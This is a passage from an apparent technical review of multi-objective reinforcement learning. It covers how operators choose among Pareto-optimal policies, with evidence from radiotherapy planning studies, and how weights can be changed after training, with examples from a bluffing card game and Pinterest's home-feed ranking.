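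The work also grows quickly with the number of objectives. If weights come in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 3,003 for six. Reymond and colleagues note that the number of optimal policies can also grow exponentially. Yang and colleagues could not run optimistic linear support on tasks with more than three objectives, because finding the corner weights took too much computation. Their own network could handle such tasks, but it was less accurate when the solution set was larger. It was close to optimal on a fruit tree with 32 leaves and noticeably worse on one with 128. Bonin and colleagues used tasks with only two or three objectives, so their results don't show how well current networks cover more.

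It is hard to compare how much training different methods need because researchers train for different numbers of steps. Bonin and colleagues saw no learning on two of their nine tasks after 150,000 steps and had to train for 400,000 on those. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) gives each method enough steps to stop improving and reports that its own method needed the fewest in every environment. However, its plots of the fronts show each algorithm's best run, so a company that trains its robot once may get a worse result.

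All these methods rely on estimates of the rewards each policy will receive, and randomness in the environment makes those estimates unstable. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) describes an agent that had to keep one objective above a threshold while doing well on another. As its estimates shifted, so did the policy it ranked best, and 20 separate training runs did not all end with the same policy. For the delivery robot, a one-point error in estimated comfort could make B appear to meet the city's minimum of 7, and the company would discover the mistake only after the robot was on the street.

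## Choosing one policy from the set

Once an algorithm has computed a set of policies for the delivery robot, someone has to decide which one the robot will run. They can set weights and let a program find the policy with the highest weighted sum of returns. They can look through the return vectors and pick a policy themselves. Or they can compare policies a few at a time while a program infers their utility function.

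### Setting weights

Weights are the easiest of these to build into a product, because the operator only enters one number per component. The hard part is knowing which numbers to enter. It is natural to read a weight as importance, so that weights of 0.5 and 0.5 mean "I care equally about speed and comfort". On the robot's original scales, equal weights pick B. Now suppose the engineers start recording comfort in units ten times smaller, which makes every comfort total ten times larger:

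| Policy | Speed | Comfort, in smaller units | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 60 | 33.5 |
| C | 3 | 70 | 36.5 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Equal weights now pick D, although neither the robot nor the pedestrians have changed. To select B again, the operator would have to put about 85 to 95% of the weight on speed, which looks like near indifference to pedestrians.

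The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. With weights w₁ on speed and w₂ on comfort, one extra point of speed offsets a loss of w₁/w₂ points of comfort. An operator can judge whether that rate is reasonable only if they know what a point of each component stands for, such as a minute saved or a pedestrian forced to step aside.

One common remedy is to rescale each component so that the worst policy in the set gets 0 and the best gets 1. This removes the dependence on units, but the meaning of the weights then depends on which policies are in the set. With weights of 0.45 on speed and 0.55 on comfort, B wins among A, B, C and D. Suppose the company then deletes A because nobody uses it. Speed now runs from 0 to 7 and comfort from 6 to 10, so B rescales to (1, 0) and D to (0, 1). The same weights now give B 0.45 and D 0.55, so the robot switches from B to D, the slowest policy.

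Weights can be a misleading guide to which goals matter most. Wheeler, West and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution*, list the weights they settled on with one hospital for planning prostate cancer treatment. The weights run from 0.044, for one measure of the dose to the rectum, to 204, for how steeply the dose falls off outside the target. If weights measured importance, the fall-off would be more than 4,000 times as important as that rectum goal. Yet the hospital had preferred to protect the rectum even if the dose fitted the target less closely. The weights don't show this preference because the goals have different units and eight separate goals protect the rectum.

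Adjusting weights also gives the operator poor feedback. An operator who moves the robot's speed weight from 0.37 to 0.66 still gets policy B, and might reasonably think the slider is broken. It would help to mark on the slider where the robot switches policies and each policy's returns, but the operator would then be choosing by those returns rather than by the weights.

### Browsing the results

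An operator who sees the return vectors can pick a policy directly, without turning their preference into weights. They can even pick C, which can't be selected with any weights. The best evidence on how well professionals choose this way comes from radiotherapy.

A radiotherapy plan has to give the tumour a high dose and spare the organs around it. Planners traditionally set weights on these goals, run an optimiser, look at the result and try again. *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans* (da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiosurgery planners still work like this. Its algorithm is meant to compute hundreds of plans fast enough for the planner to explore them while the patient waits.

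In this alternative, known as Pareto navigation, the software computes a set of plans in advance and gives the planner a slider for each goal. The system used in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) computes between n + 1 and about 4n plans for n goals. When the planner moves a slider to improve one goal, the system blends the stored plans and immediately redraws the dose map, so the planner sees how the improvement worsens results on other goals.

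The software optimises a treatment plan for one patient without reinforcement learning, so the studies test only the selection step. Blending plans is also easier than blending the robot's policies, because doses from different beams add up. A robot that averaged the steering commands of B and D might behave like neither.

Navigation appears to save a lot of time. In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners* (Kierkels, Visser and colleagues, 2015), three novices used navigation to plan treatment for 20 patients with head and neck cancer. They averaged 43 minutes per plan, while conventional planning by staff with at least five years' experience took roughly 205 minutes. In *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, a study of stomach cancer, the median active planning time fell from 90.8 to 37.3 minutes.

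The evidence on quality is more mixed. Two specialists rated the head and neck plans without knowing who had made them, and gave the novices' plans 3.6 out of 5 and the conventional plans 3.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .29). When they saw both plans for a patient side by side, they preferred the conventional one 60% of the time. That is a good result for beginners, although the two groups used different software. The novices' plans lowered the predicted risk of a dry mouth from 27.1% to 18.7%. They did not lower the predicted risk of swallowing problems, which Kierkels and colleagues had expected because no slider controlled the dose to the swallowing muscles.

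A smaller study found a much clearer advantage. In *Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer*, two physicians rated all nine navigated plans above the clinic's approved plans. But the approved plans came from different software, so navigation may not explain the whole difference.

Müller and colleagues came closer to isolating the choice, because both sets of plans in their study came from Pareto navigation. Dosimetrists, the staff who normally prepare plans, had made one set for treatment. Physicians then made new plans for 22 of their own past patients. Prostate cancer plans used about 9 sliders and took 10 minutes on average, while brain tumour plans used about 15 and took 16 minutes. Compared with estimates from staff interviews, making the plans themselves saved physicians about 30% of their time on brain tumours once they had practised, but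 no time on prostate cancer.

Two weeks later, the physicians compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was which. They preferred their own plan for 5 patients and the dosimetrist's for 12, and had no preference for the other 5. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result does not support the idea that people who can explore the trade-offs themselves end up with the plan they like best. The physicians may have settled on a plan too early, or their priorities may have shifted. In one brain tumour case, the physician wanted a plan halfway between the two.

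Experience may matter too. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* warns that navigation varies with the physician's experience and is demanding for beginners. The novices in the head and neck study probably had an easier task because a table with coloured markers showed them which clinical criteria each plan met.

Wheeler and colleagues used navigation to make one choice for many patients. They explored the trade-offs on a hospital's past cases, stored the resulting weights, and applied them to new cases with an automated planner. In a demonstration, switching between two stored settings changed the average rectum dose by 7.4 Gy (gray, the unit of radiation dose) for the patient used to choose the settings and by 8.7 Gy for nine others, so the choice carried over fairly well. At two hospitals, blinded reviewers judged 31 of 40 automated plans better than the plans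 staff had made by hand, though the automation itself may account for some of that gain.

### Answering comparisons

People who can't name an exchange rate may still know which of two results they prefer. If the operator's utility function is a weighted sum, the robot needs only two answers to choose a policy. If the operator prefers B to A, the weight on speed must be below 2/3, and if they also prefer B to D, it must be above 4/11. That leaves only the range where B is best.

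A single careless answer could rule out the right policy. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020) addresses this risk by keeping a probability distribution over the possible weights. Each answer makes some weights more likely and others less so, and the program chooses its next question to reduce the uncertainty.

The program also has to assume the right kind of utility function. The city that wants the fastest robot with a comfort of at least 7 prefers C to both B and D. In a weighted sum, preferring C to B requires a speed weight below 0.2, and preferring C to D requires one above 0.5. No weight meets both requirements, so a program that assumed a weighted sum would have to treat one of the city's accurate answers as a mistake.

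Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, make a weaker assumption, that more of any component is never worse. They model the utility function with a Gaussian process, which gives every return vector an estimated utility and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. For the robot, the procedure would go like this:

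1. Show the operator two return vectors, such as A's and B's, and ask which is better.
2. Treat the answer as evidence that may be wrong. If u is the true utility, σ the size of the operator's typical error and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of preferring B is Φ[(u(B) − u(A)) / (σ√2)]. This is 50% if the two are equally good and approaches 100% as B's advantage grows.
3. Update the estimated utility of every policy. Preferring B also raises the estimates for policies with similar returns.
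4. Pick the next policy to show by its expected improvement, the average amount by which it might beat the best one so far. A policy can score well here because its estimate is high or because the program knows little about it.
5. Repeat until the operator is satisfied, then run the policy they rate highest.

The program starts by assuming that the operator values all components equally, and drops this assumption after five questions. In simulations the assumption helped at first, but keeping it too long did more harm than good. The program also adds comparisons in which every real policy beats an imaginary one with the worst value on every component and loses to an imaginary one with the best value on every component. It never shows the operator these imaginary policies, since asking about impossible results could raise false hopes.

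Zintgraf and colleagues compared several ways of asking operators which policies they prefer. With pairwise questions, the operator compares each new policy only with the current favorite, so an operator who prefers B to A, then C to B, then C to D never says whether D is better than B. With ranking, the operator inserts each new policy into an ordered list, which also shows how D compares with B. In tests on simulated users with five objectives, ranking generally led to the best choices and pairwise questions to the worst.

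Real people, though, reached a similar average utility with every type of question. Fifty online participants had one minute with each type to find a good job among 50 offers that differed in salary, probation period and days of working from home. Each participant acted for an imaginary person whose preferences the researchers described in words. Participants answered about 15 pairwise questions in the minute but only 8 to 10 of the others. Most preferred ranking, though they more often felt that the program understood them when it asked pairwise questions. The paper's claim that its new strategies outperform pairwise questions therefore holds only for the simulated users. Because the preferences were assigned, as in the experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues, the study doesn't test whether the questions help people work out what they themselves want.

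A second test used the real preferences of two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam. They chose among 75 settings for the traffic signals in a busy area, with 11 objectives covering delays and queues. Both preferred ranking to pairwise comparison, and they needed 8 and 12 ranking questions, compared with 22 and 20 pairwise ones. They chose the same setting with ranking but different settings with pairwise questions, so at least one expert's choice must have depended on the type of question. Nobody knows the experts' true utilities, so the test can't show which choice was better.

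### When neither option is better

Someone asked to compare A with D may be unable to say which is better. Programs that learn from preferences usually force an answer or discard the question. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable. The paper argues that "incomparable" is useful information because it shows where the objectives conflict.

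In their model, each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's advantages on each:

- First is better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- Second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- Equivalent: α
- Incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The constants α, β and γ describe the person. B scores one point higher than E on both speed and comfort. For a person with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, the most likely answer is that B is better, with a probability of 47%. B scores 7 points higher than D on speed but 4 points lower on comfort, and the same person would answer "incomparable" with a probability of over 99%.

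This lets people answer more honestly, but it doesn't finish the selection. For any two policies on the front with different returns, each is better on at least one objective, so a person could answer "incomparable" every time. The program would then learn that speed and comfort conflict, but not which policy to run. Drago and colleagues use the answers to learn a reward with several components. A multi-objective method can then use that reward to compute a set of policies, from which someone still has to choose.

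### Many objectives and similar policies

The Amsterdam experts' 75 settings and 11 objectives would fill a table with 825 numbers, too many to weigh by eye. Sliders also become impractical when there are many goals. Wheeler and colleagues build a plan for every combination of a few values per goal, so with five values each, four goals need 625 plans and ten goals need almost 10 million. They therefore usually explore fewer than five goals at a time and leave the others for later rounds, which means people make the early choices before they can see all the later trade-offs.

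Grouping similar policies shortens the list, but the grouping depends on what counts as similar. As the submarine example at the start showed, policies with nearly equal returns can behave very differently. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, therefore group policies by both returns and behaviour. To summarise a policy's behaviour, they run it 50 times and keep the five states that HIGHLIGHTS ranks as most important. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

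I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

An evolutionary algorithm searches for groupings of policies that work well on two separate measures: how far apart the policies are in their returns and how far apart they are in their five states. It returns several groupings, ranging from those based mostly on returns to those based mostly on behaviour, and the user picks one.

Osika and colleagues looked most closely at a simulated car on a motorway, with rewards for speed, avoiding collisions and keeping to the right. Training produced 12 policies. All of them avoided collisions well, so the only remaining trade-off was between speed and lane position. Grouping the policies by returns and grouping them by behaviour gave very different clusters, which often agreed no more than chance would predict. Three of the policies were fast and had similar returns. Videos showed that two of them overtook flexibly,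 while the third kept a long distance from the car in front and was much more hesitant about overtaking. Someone who saw only the returns would have had no reason to prefer one of the three over another.

Osika and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method outperformed a standard clustering algorithm in four environments. Its score was clearly better in one (2.45 against 1.75), but the other three were close, with the standard algorithm slightly ahead in one. Their measure of behaviour is crude because it compares the states a policy reaches but not the actions it takes in them, so two policies that react differently to the same situation may look alike. They suggest showing non-technical users one typical policy from each group, but they did not test whether this helps anyone choose.

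### Whose choice counts

Even experts with the same goals disagree about the same options. In the study by Müller and colleagues, a second physician also compared the ten pairs of prostate plans. The physician who had done the planning preferred the dosimetrists' plans by 6 to 2, but the second physician preferred the first physician's plans by 5 to 3. In *Automated radiotherapy planning for volumetric modulated arc therapy in lung cancer*, four physicians compared automated and manual plans for 15 patients. Two chose the manual plan five times each, and another chose it once.

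Disagreement is harder to settle when people want different things. Suppose the delivery company cares only about speed, while residents put a weight of 0.4 on speed and 0.6 on comfort:

| Policy | Company's score | Residents' score | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| C | 3 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

B is better than C and D for both parties, so the dispute is between A, which the company wants, and B, which the residents want. Choosing the policy with the highest average score gives A, while choosing the one with the highest score for the worse-off party gives B. The scaling problem affects the average here too, because B would have the higher average if the residents expressed the same preferences on a scale twice as large.

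*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids merging such preferences too early. Its system learns a separate reward model from each "teacher", a person or group who compares pairs of the agent's behaviours, then trains a set of policies that balance the teachers' preferences in different ways. Each component of the reward now represents one teacher's preferences, and its weight sets how much they count relative to the others'. Each stakeholder selects the policy that suits them best, and the system does not infer a compromise. This works if everyone can have their own robot, but the company and the residents have to share one.

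The system also takes each teacher's weights on the underlying objectives as an input, then asks them the unusual question of how they would judge behaviours under slightly different weights. There would be little need to infer the preferences of a person who could answer this reliably. Adikari and colleagues report that their system still learns effective compromises with an ordinary reward model, which doesn't require such judgements.

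*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* deals with disagreement about the rule for combining people's scores. It considers a family of rules called generalised p-means, which for n people with scores u₁ to uₙ are:

Mₚ = [(u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and at minus infinity only the worst-off person matters. The paper's algorithms search for a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every p in this range. For the robot, B alone would be enough, because it has the best score for the worst-off party and its average of 6.7 is within 5% of A's. The city could then choose B without first settling the argument about fairness. When no single policy comes close under every rule, the portfolio narrows the options, but someone with the authority to decide must still choose how much the worst-off should count.

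## Changing the weights after training

Preferences can change after someone has chosen a policy. Suppose the delivery company trained its robot for speed alone, and the city now wants speed and comfort to count equally. Without more training, the company has three options. It can keep the component values the robot has already learned and multiply them by the new weights. It can switch to another policy that it stored earlier. Or it can combine the values of several stored policies into a new policy. (A weight-conditioned policy would accept the new weights directly, but only if the company had already trained one across the whole range of weights.)

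### Reweighting one policy's values

A trip with only two decisions is enough to show how the first option can fail. The robot picks a road, then either hurries or yields to pedestrians. Each choice earns a reward for (speed, comfort), and there is no discounting:

| First choice | Second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Main road (4, 0) | Hurry (4, 0) | (8, 0) |
| Main road (4, 0) | Yield (1, 2) | (5, 2) |
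| Side street (1, 1) | Hurry (2, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Side street (1, 1) | Yield (0, 9) | (1, 10) |

A robot rewarded only for speed takes the main road and hurries. It would hurry on the side street too, so its component values are (8, 0) for the main road and (3, 1) for the side street.

With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, those values become 4 for the main road and 2 for the side street, so the robot stays on the main road. There it hurries as before, because hurrying is worth 2 and yielding is worth 1.5. Its total score is 4, although taking the side street and yielding would have scored 5.5.

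The robot's values are correct for the old policy. The side street is worth 2 to a robot that hurries once it gets there. The reweighted robot would yield there instead, because yielding is now worth 4.5 and hurrying only 1. But it never reaches that decision, because it makes its first choice as if it would follow the old policy afterward.

The side street is the better choice whenever the weight on speed is below 10/17, or about 0.59, but the reweighted robot takes it only when the weight is below 1/6. With a weight of 0.2 on speed, the robot takes the main road and yields, which scores 2.6, while the side street would score 8.2. An operator would see the robot yield to pedestrians more often and might reasonably conclude that the change had worked.

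Reweighting helped a little, since the old policy would have scored only 1.6 with those weights. Bellman's policy improvement theorem guarantees that an agent that always picks the best action according to a policy's exact values does at least as well as that policy. But it can still do much worse than the best policy.

### Switching policies and combining them

Suppose the company has also stored a policy trained for comfort alone. This policy takes the side street and yields there, for a total of (1, 10). It would also yield on the main road. To decide whether to switch, the company only has to compare the two policies' totals under the new weights. The speed policy scores 4 and the comfort policy scores 5.5, so the robot should run the comfort policy.

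The third option is generalised policy improvement, which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced as a way to reuse old policies when rewards change. Their "successor features" are the expected future totals of recorded reward features, so they are the same thing as component values. At every step, the agent looks up what each action is worth under each stored policy, using the new weights w. It then takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

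π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ [w · Qᵢ(s, a)]

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the list of component values for stored policy i. With equal weights, the robot's first decision looks like this:

| First choice | Value under the speed policy | Value under the comfort policy | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Side street | 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The robot takes the side street, yields and scores 5.5. The comfort policy's values correct the forecast that misled the reweighted robot.

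On this short trip, switching policies would have worked as well as combining them, but combining them can do better on a longer trip. If both routes had a last stretch where the robot could earn (3, 0) by dashing or (0, 1) by strolling, the speed policy would score 5.5 and the comfort policy 6. The combined policy would take the side street and yield, like the comfort policy, then dash, like the speed policy. It would score 7, the best possible result.

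Barreto and colleagues prove a minimum for what the combined policy can achieve from any state and action:

value of the combined policy ≥ highest value of any stored policy − 2ε/(1 − γ)

The term ε is the largest possible error in any stored value estimate under the new weights. If the estimates are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy. Otherwise, with γ = 0.99, it can fall short of the best stored policy by up to 200 times ε, so an error of 0.05 could put it up to 10 points below.

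Combining policies reduces the original fault, but even with exact values the combined policy may not be close to the best. Suppose the final dash earns (6, 0) instead of (3, 0). The speed policy then scores 7 and the comfort policy still scores 6, so the robot takes the main road at the first junction and finishes with 7. Taking the side street, yielding and then dashing would have scored 8.5. The robot undervalues the side street because no stored policy both yields there and dashes afterwards.

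*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* proves that if the stored policies form a convex coverage set and their values are exact, the combined policy is optimal for every choice of weights. Switching to the best stored policy is also optimal in that case, because the set already contains the best policy for any weights. Combining is therefore most useful while the set is incomplete. In the paper's version of the submarine task, combining three stored policies was enough to reproduce every policy in the convex coverage set. In a harder task with a simulated robot arm, the combined policy clearly outperformed the best stored one until about the fifth round of training.

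In the same paper, the researchers changed the weights at random every 10,000 steps after training was complete. Their combined policies always matched or outperformed the competing methods. An ordinary deep Q-learning agent had to relearn after each change and struggled to keep up.

In an earlier experiment by Barreto and colleagues, an agent collected objects in a building with four rooms, and the value of each type of object changed every 20,000 steps, 250 times in all. Its average return was more than twice that of a competing method that also reused old policies. But the agent kept learning after each change, so the result shows faster adaptation rather than revision without training. The method remains in use in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which relies on the same rule to transfer what an agent has learned to new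 tasks.

### Making an agent lie less

Many developers will have only one trained agent, so it matters how well simple reweighting works in practice. *Strategy Masking* tests it in Coup, a card game about bluffing. Each player holds two hidden cards, and each card permits certain actions. Players can claim a card they don't have, but an opponent can challenge the claim, and whoever turns out to be wrong loses a card. The last player with any cards wins.

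The reward has four components. The agent earns 10 points for winning and 1 point each for a successful lie, a successful challenge, and provoking an opponent into a mistaken challenge. During training, winning had a weight of 1 and the other three each had a weight of 0. The network still learned values for all four, but only the value for winning affected the agent's choices.

The researchers then set the weight on lying to various values between −5 and 5 and ran 5,000 games with each. At a weight of 1, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies. Higher weights led to even more lying and fewer wins. With negative weights, lying fell almost to zero and the win rate barely changed. Against opponents that were harder for each version of the agent, it won less often overall, but the pattern was similar.

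They suggest that lying is useful in only a few situations in Coup. An agent that avoids lying would then have to change only a few decisions, whereas one that seeks to lie would have to do so even when it is risky. If that is right, the result may not carry over to tasks where the unwanted behaviour is central to success.

The experiment shows that changing one weight can suppress a behaviour without retraining. It doesn't show that the new behaviour is close to the best for the new weights, because the researchers didn't train another agent with a penalty for lying from the start. The win rate stayed steady, but an honest agent trained that way might win more. Despite its name, the component counts only lies that succeed, so a negative weight doesn't penalise lies that an opponent catches.

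The paper's convergence theorem doesn't show that the values for lying are accurate either. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, it guarantees that the weighted sum of the component values converges to the optimal value for the weights used in training. Lying had a weight of 0 during training, so its values contributed nothing to that sum and could be badly wrong even if the sum was exactly right. The researchers acknowledge this gap, which affects the component whose weight they changed.

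Even accurate values for lying would have the side-street problem, because they would predict the future lies of an agent that plays only to win, not those of an agent that has started to avoid lying. The researchers guess that a training weight of 0 makes later changes safest, since moving from 0 to a penalty is a smaller shift than moving from a reward to a penalty, but this is still an open question.

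### How Pinterest adjusts its home feed

*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* describes the best-documented case of adjustable weights in a real product, the recommender system for Pinterest's home feed. When someone opens the feed, a ranking model predicts how they will respond to each of about 2,000 posts, called Pins. For each Pin, the system multiplies the predictions by ranking weights and adds the results to get a score, then shows the Pins with the highest scores. Pinterest used to apply the same ranking weights to everyone, and changing them often took weeks or months of analysis and experiments.

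In the new system, an agent chooses two of the ranking weights separately for each request. One is for saves, and the other is for "P2P impressions", which occur when a user sees a Pin in the context of a related Pin. Together, the predictions that these weights apply to account for almost 90% of a typical Pin's score. The agent can choose among seven values for each weight, which gives it 49 possible actions.

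Its network has two outputs, or value heads, one per reward component. The first estimates the probability that a request will lead to at least one save, and the second does the same for related impressions. A single setting, α, determines how much each component counts:

score(a) = α Q_related(s, a) + (1 − α) Q_save(s, a)

The agent picks the action with the highest score, and each action is a set of ranking weights. The trade-off α is a second level of weights, which Pinterest can revise. Changing α changes which ranking weights the agent selects for each user.

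The discount factor is 0, so every request is a separate, one-step decision. A component value is then the expected immediate reward. There is no later action for an old policy to choose, so the fault in the two-step example cannot arise. If the estimates are accurate, the agent picks the best of its 49 actions for any value of α.

Because of this simplicity, the agent does not account for what happens after a request, such as a user gradually losing interest and leaving the site. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and suggest extending the system to longer-term goals. Its component values would then depend on later decisions, and changing α could lead the agent to wrong choices in the same way as changing the robot's weights.

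Pinterest chose ranking weights at random for up to 1.25% of requests and trained the network on 14 days of the resulting data. It then used another seven days of data to forecast the effect of 25 settings of α. For each setting, it averaged the rewards from only the requests where the random choice matched the agent's, about 1 in 49. Discarding the dominated settings left an estimated Pareto front that managers could use to choose a trade-off.

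Pinterest tested three settings on live users for two weeks, with 1% of home feed traffic for each. These are the changes relative to the existing feed:

| α | Saves, forecast | Saves, result | Related impressions, forecast | Related impressions, result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

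Raising α brought more related impressions and fewer saves, as intended. The highest setting also increased the number of "successful sessions", those with at least one important positive action, by 0.13%. All three settings used the same trained network, so changing α changed the trade-off without retraining.

Operators change the weights in the live service's configuration, where they can also switch back to the old fixed ranking weights. The system uses those fixed weights automatically if the agent fails or takes too long. The agent runs while the ranking model makes its predictions, so it adds no measurable delay.

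### How far to trust the forecasts

Managers choose α from the forecasts, so their ability to revise the trade-off depends on those forecasts being reliable. The researchers report correlations between forecasts and results of 0.999 for saves and 0.986 for related impressions, but each is based on only three settings. Under standard statistical assumptions, three pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation at least as strong as 0.986, positive or negative, about 11% of the time.

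A high correlation also doesn't mean that the forecasts have the right size or even the right sign. This became clear when Pinterest let α differ between three groups of users. Core users had saved a Pin on at least 4 of the last 28 days, casual users had been active on at least 4 of those days, and a third group contained everyone else. The researchers again ran three tests, ranging from settings that favoured saves to settings that favoured related impressions. These are some of the results, in that order:

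| Group and component | Forecasts | Results | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users, saves | +10.34%, +5.04%, +2.36% | +7.62%, +3.36%, +1.90% | 0.996 |
| Everyone else, saves | +4.87%, +3.12%, +0.70% | +1.70%, −1.42%, −2.44% | 0.929 |
| Core users, related impressions | +0.75% in all three tests | −0.30%, −0.20%, −0.33% | not applicable |

In the middle row, the correlation is 0.929 even though two of the three forecasts had the wrong sign. One forecast for that group was a 3.12% rise in saves, but saves fell by 1.42%. Across all three groups and both components, 7 of the 18 forecasts had the wrong sign.

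Some of these errors are small enough to be noise. Core users had the same α of 0.28 in every test, yet their saves changed by −0.09%, +0.36% and −0.11%. Because the policy was identical, that spread of almost half a percentage point reflects chance differences between the tests. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the fall in core users' related impressions, which was similar in all three tests.

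Selection may also have made the forecasts too optimistic. The researchers aimed to test only settings they expected to harm neither component, though the setting of 0.17 in the first experiment didn't meet this rule. All 18 group forecasts were positive. When people pick the most promising of many noisy estimates, they tend to pick some that are too high by luck.

The forecasts were still useful for ranking settings. In the first experiment and among casual users, they correctly predicted which settings would bring more saves and which would bring more related impressions. They were much less reliable for predicting whether a setting would beat the existing feed, so although Pinterest can change α in moments, it still needs a live test to find out whether the change is an improvement.

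### Personalisation or revisability

The gains in engagement could have come from better average ranking weights rather than from choosing weights separately for each request. To check this, the researchers gave a group of users fixed weights equal to the agent's averages. For example, the fixed weight on related impressions rose from 9.1 to 11.83.

| Version | Saves | Related impressions | Successful sessions |
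|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights at the agent's averages | −0.24% | +0.07% | +0.02% |
| Weights chosen for each request | +0.12% | +0.21% | +0.11% |

The fixed weights didn't reproduce the gains, so the gains came from personalisation. This comparison doesn't measure the benefit of being able to change α later, because an agent with a single permanent trade-off could also choose different ranking weights for different users.

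Pinterest had already built such an agent for its advertisements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a policy directly on one weighted reward that combined estimated revenue with estimated value to users. They avoided learning a value function because the rewards were too noisy. Compared with manual tuning, their system raised the click rate on advertisements by 9.7% in the traffic where it ran. The two systems' results aren't directly comparable, but the older one shows that personalisation doesn't require separate component values. The newer system can also switch to another trade-off without training another policy.

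It is unclear whether Pinterest has used that ability since launch. The paper reports no later change to α, and there seems to be no later public account of one. The live tests show that several settings can work at the same time for different users, but not how well a change would work months later, when the users and the ranking model may be different.

### When retraining is unavoidable

Changing the weights can't correct stored values that no longer match the environment. Barreto and colleagues assume that only the rewards change, while the environment responds to the agent's actions as before. In one of their examples, a factory's production line stays the same while the prices of its goods vary. The new prices are new weights, but if the production line changed, the stored values would be out of date.

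Pinterest's agent can keep working after routine updates to the ranking model as long as the predictions keep their meaning. The researchers say the agent needs retraining if those predictions shift so much that its choices no longer suit them, or if Pinterest adds or removes one of the ranking weights it controls. The feed can run on its fixed weights while Pinterest collects new data.

Some recent papers claim that their methods work in new environments without retraining. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* trained a policy on six simulated movement tasks and tested it on ten unfamiliar tasks, such as pressing a button. The policy covered the trade-off between speed and effort better than a competing method on all ten. However, the test didn't measure whether the policy completed the tasks, so a policy could score well without completing any of them.

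A new reward component, such as noise, usually requires retraining too, because the agent has not learned a value for the new weight to multiply. However, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the performance guarantees to rewards that aren't exact weighted sums of the recorded features. This should help most if the new component closely follows the old ones, for example if the robot is noisy mainly when it moves fast.

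*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a network that takes in a code representing the whole reward function, so the number of components can change. The researchers trained it on a simulated hopping robot with two components, then tested it with three and four, adding rewards for things like jump height. They report that it handled the additions without retraining, while an earlier version of the method did not. But jump height depends on movements that the agent already controls and observes. Adding a noise component would be harder for a delivery robot that has no microphone to measure it.

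Even if the environment and components stay the same, the stored policies may all perform poorly if the new weights differ greatly from the old ones. Barreto and colleagues suggest training and storing another policy whenever the new weights are further than some threshold from those of every stored policy. Their bound on the performance loss is usually too loose to set that threshold, so the company would have to find one by testing. If the city insists on policy C, which no weights select, the company must train again unless it has already stored that policy.

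## Adjustable trade-offs in language and image models

A delivery robot can time its own trips, but no sensor measures whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or harmless, so developers train other models to score these qualities. They can use the scores as reward components and apply both techniques to language and image models: separate value estimates and adjustable weights.

### Learned scores as reward components

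A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model receives a reward only when the answer is complete. The image models in this section start from random noise and remove it step by step, and they also receive a reward only for the finished picture.

*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the usual source of these rewards. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers and a label for every objective that records which answer is better. A separate reward model for each objective learns to predict the labels, typically with the Bradley–Terry formula:

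P(answer 1 is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(answer 1) − r(answer 2)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to all of them would change nothing. A harmlessness score of 0.8 therefore means little by itself. Developers then fine-tune the language model to maximise a weighted sum of the scores for its answers.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, also subtract a penalty when the model strays far from its original behaviour. This penalty affects the trade-off too, but the user cannot control it.

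Their training method includes a form of reward decomposition. It keeps a separate value estimate for each objective, which predicts the score that objective's reward model will give the answer. But the estimates are used only to improve training, and users never see them.

### Averaging the parameters of separate models

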